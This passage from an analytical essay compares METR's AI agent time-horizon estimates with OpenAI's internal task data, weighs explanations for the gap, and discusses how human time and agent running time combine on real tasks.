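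For the best models on 1 September, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

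OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Taking 2.83 and 5.66 hours as the middle of the two bands on a logarithmic scale, the slope of METR's curve through both October results is

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65}}{\ln 5.66 - \ln 2.83} \approx 0.66$$

This curve crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure for OpenAI. On METR's tasks, the best recent horizon is about 40 hours at 50%, and the usual ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons implies seven to ten hours at 80%.

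| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | About 40 hours | About 7 to 10 hours |
| Tasks from OpenAI's researchers | About 2.2 hours | About 16 minutes |
| Ratio | 18 | 24 to 37 |

The gap is therefore real, but its size depends on the comparison. Naam's choice of an 80% success threshold makes it larger, because success on OpenAI's tasks falls more gradually with length and many short tasks fail too. His 80% horizon of 26.7 hours also seems high. At METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, it would imply a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, far above the working week that recent models have reached.

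In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that ECI may not be the best measure for extending METR's trend. The high 26.7-hour estimate gives this objection some support, but the gap in the table doesn't depend on ECI.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little data from Anthropic to test this, and he criticises the company for not publishing more. A lead by Anthropic could explain part of the difference between the best models and OpenAI's internal results, but not a 33-fold gap between two estimates for the same models.

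The remaining objection is that some tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. A researcher may ask for a fix that can't work, whereas METR tries to make its tasks fair. If 30% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have completed 66% of the feasible tasks that take two to four hours and 50% of those that take four to eight. The 80% horizon on feasible tasks would then be about 1.3 hours, which is nearly five times 16 minutes but still well short of seven hours.

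More of the gap could come from a difference in whose hours are counted. METR found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same tasks. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, that ratio would turn 2.2 hours into 11 to 40 contractor hours, which could close most or all of the gap at 50%. The ratio comes from only a few tasks, so this explanation is only plausible. But if it's correct, Naam is right that METR's horizons overstate how much of an experienced employee's work an agent can do, even though METR's measurements are sound on their own terms.

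### Whether length would still limit an agent

Some people expect much more from the milestone. One participant in an online debate about AI timelines claimed that task length would not limit AIs with reliable one-month horizons in any way that it doesn't also limit humans. Asked whether this meant the horizon as METR measures it, the participant said the claim was more about the "true" horizon, presumably the one that agents have on real work. The participant still found the claim fairly plausible for METR-style horizons on well-scoped AI research and development that people can do remotely.

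The argument has some force, because people can't remember every detail of a long project either. They keep notes, hold meetings and hand work to colleagues. If Cotra is right that long projects divide into tasks of a few weeks, an agent that reliably completes month-long tasks could do most of the pieces of a longer project.

But the claim requires much more than METR's milestone. "Reliable" suggests at least 80% success, and an agent with an 80% horizon of one month would have a 50% horizon of four to six months. At the current pace, agents would reach that level seven to nine months after the 50% horizon reaches one month. Reaching it on real work would take longer still if the gap in OpenAI's data persists.

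An agent could also be worse than people even if task length did not limit it, as models were at METR's task of scoring philosophical arguments. Over a month, such an agent might remember everything and work steadily but choose the wrong things to work on.

### Human time and running time together

Real tasks already include every combination of long and short human times and agent runs. Both were short in an experiment Clark describes, in which Anthropic had people get a four-legged robot to complete a set of tasks. In August 2025, people working with Claude Opus 4.1 took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 worked alone and did all the tasks in under ten minutes, except that it failed to move a ball back to its starting position.

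An agent monitoring a training run can be active for much longer than a person would spend on the same task. Someone who checks a two-week run for ten minutes twice a day spends less than five hours on it. An agent that watches throughout would be active for 336 hours, although it might need to remember little more than what a healthy run looks like and what has gone wrong so far.

| | Short agent run | Long agent run |
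|---|---|---|
| **Short in human time** | Robot tasks: about three hours for people with AI help, under ten minutes for the agent | Monitoring a two-week training run: under five hours of a person's attention, two weeks on duty for the agent |
| **Long in human time** | Rebuilding gotree: an estimated two to 17 weeks for a person, 14 hours for the agent | Rebuilding one of the largest MirrorCode programs: an estimated weeks to months for a person, 19 days for the agent, probably without passing every test |
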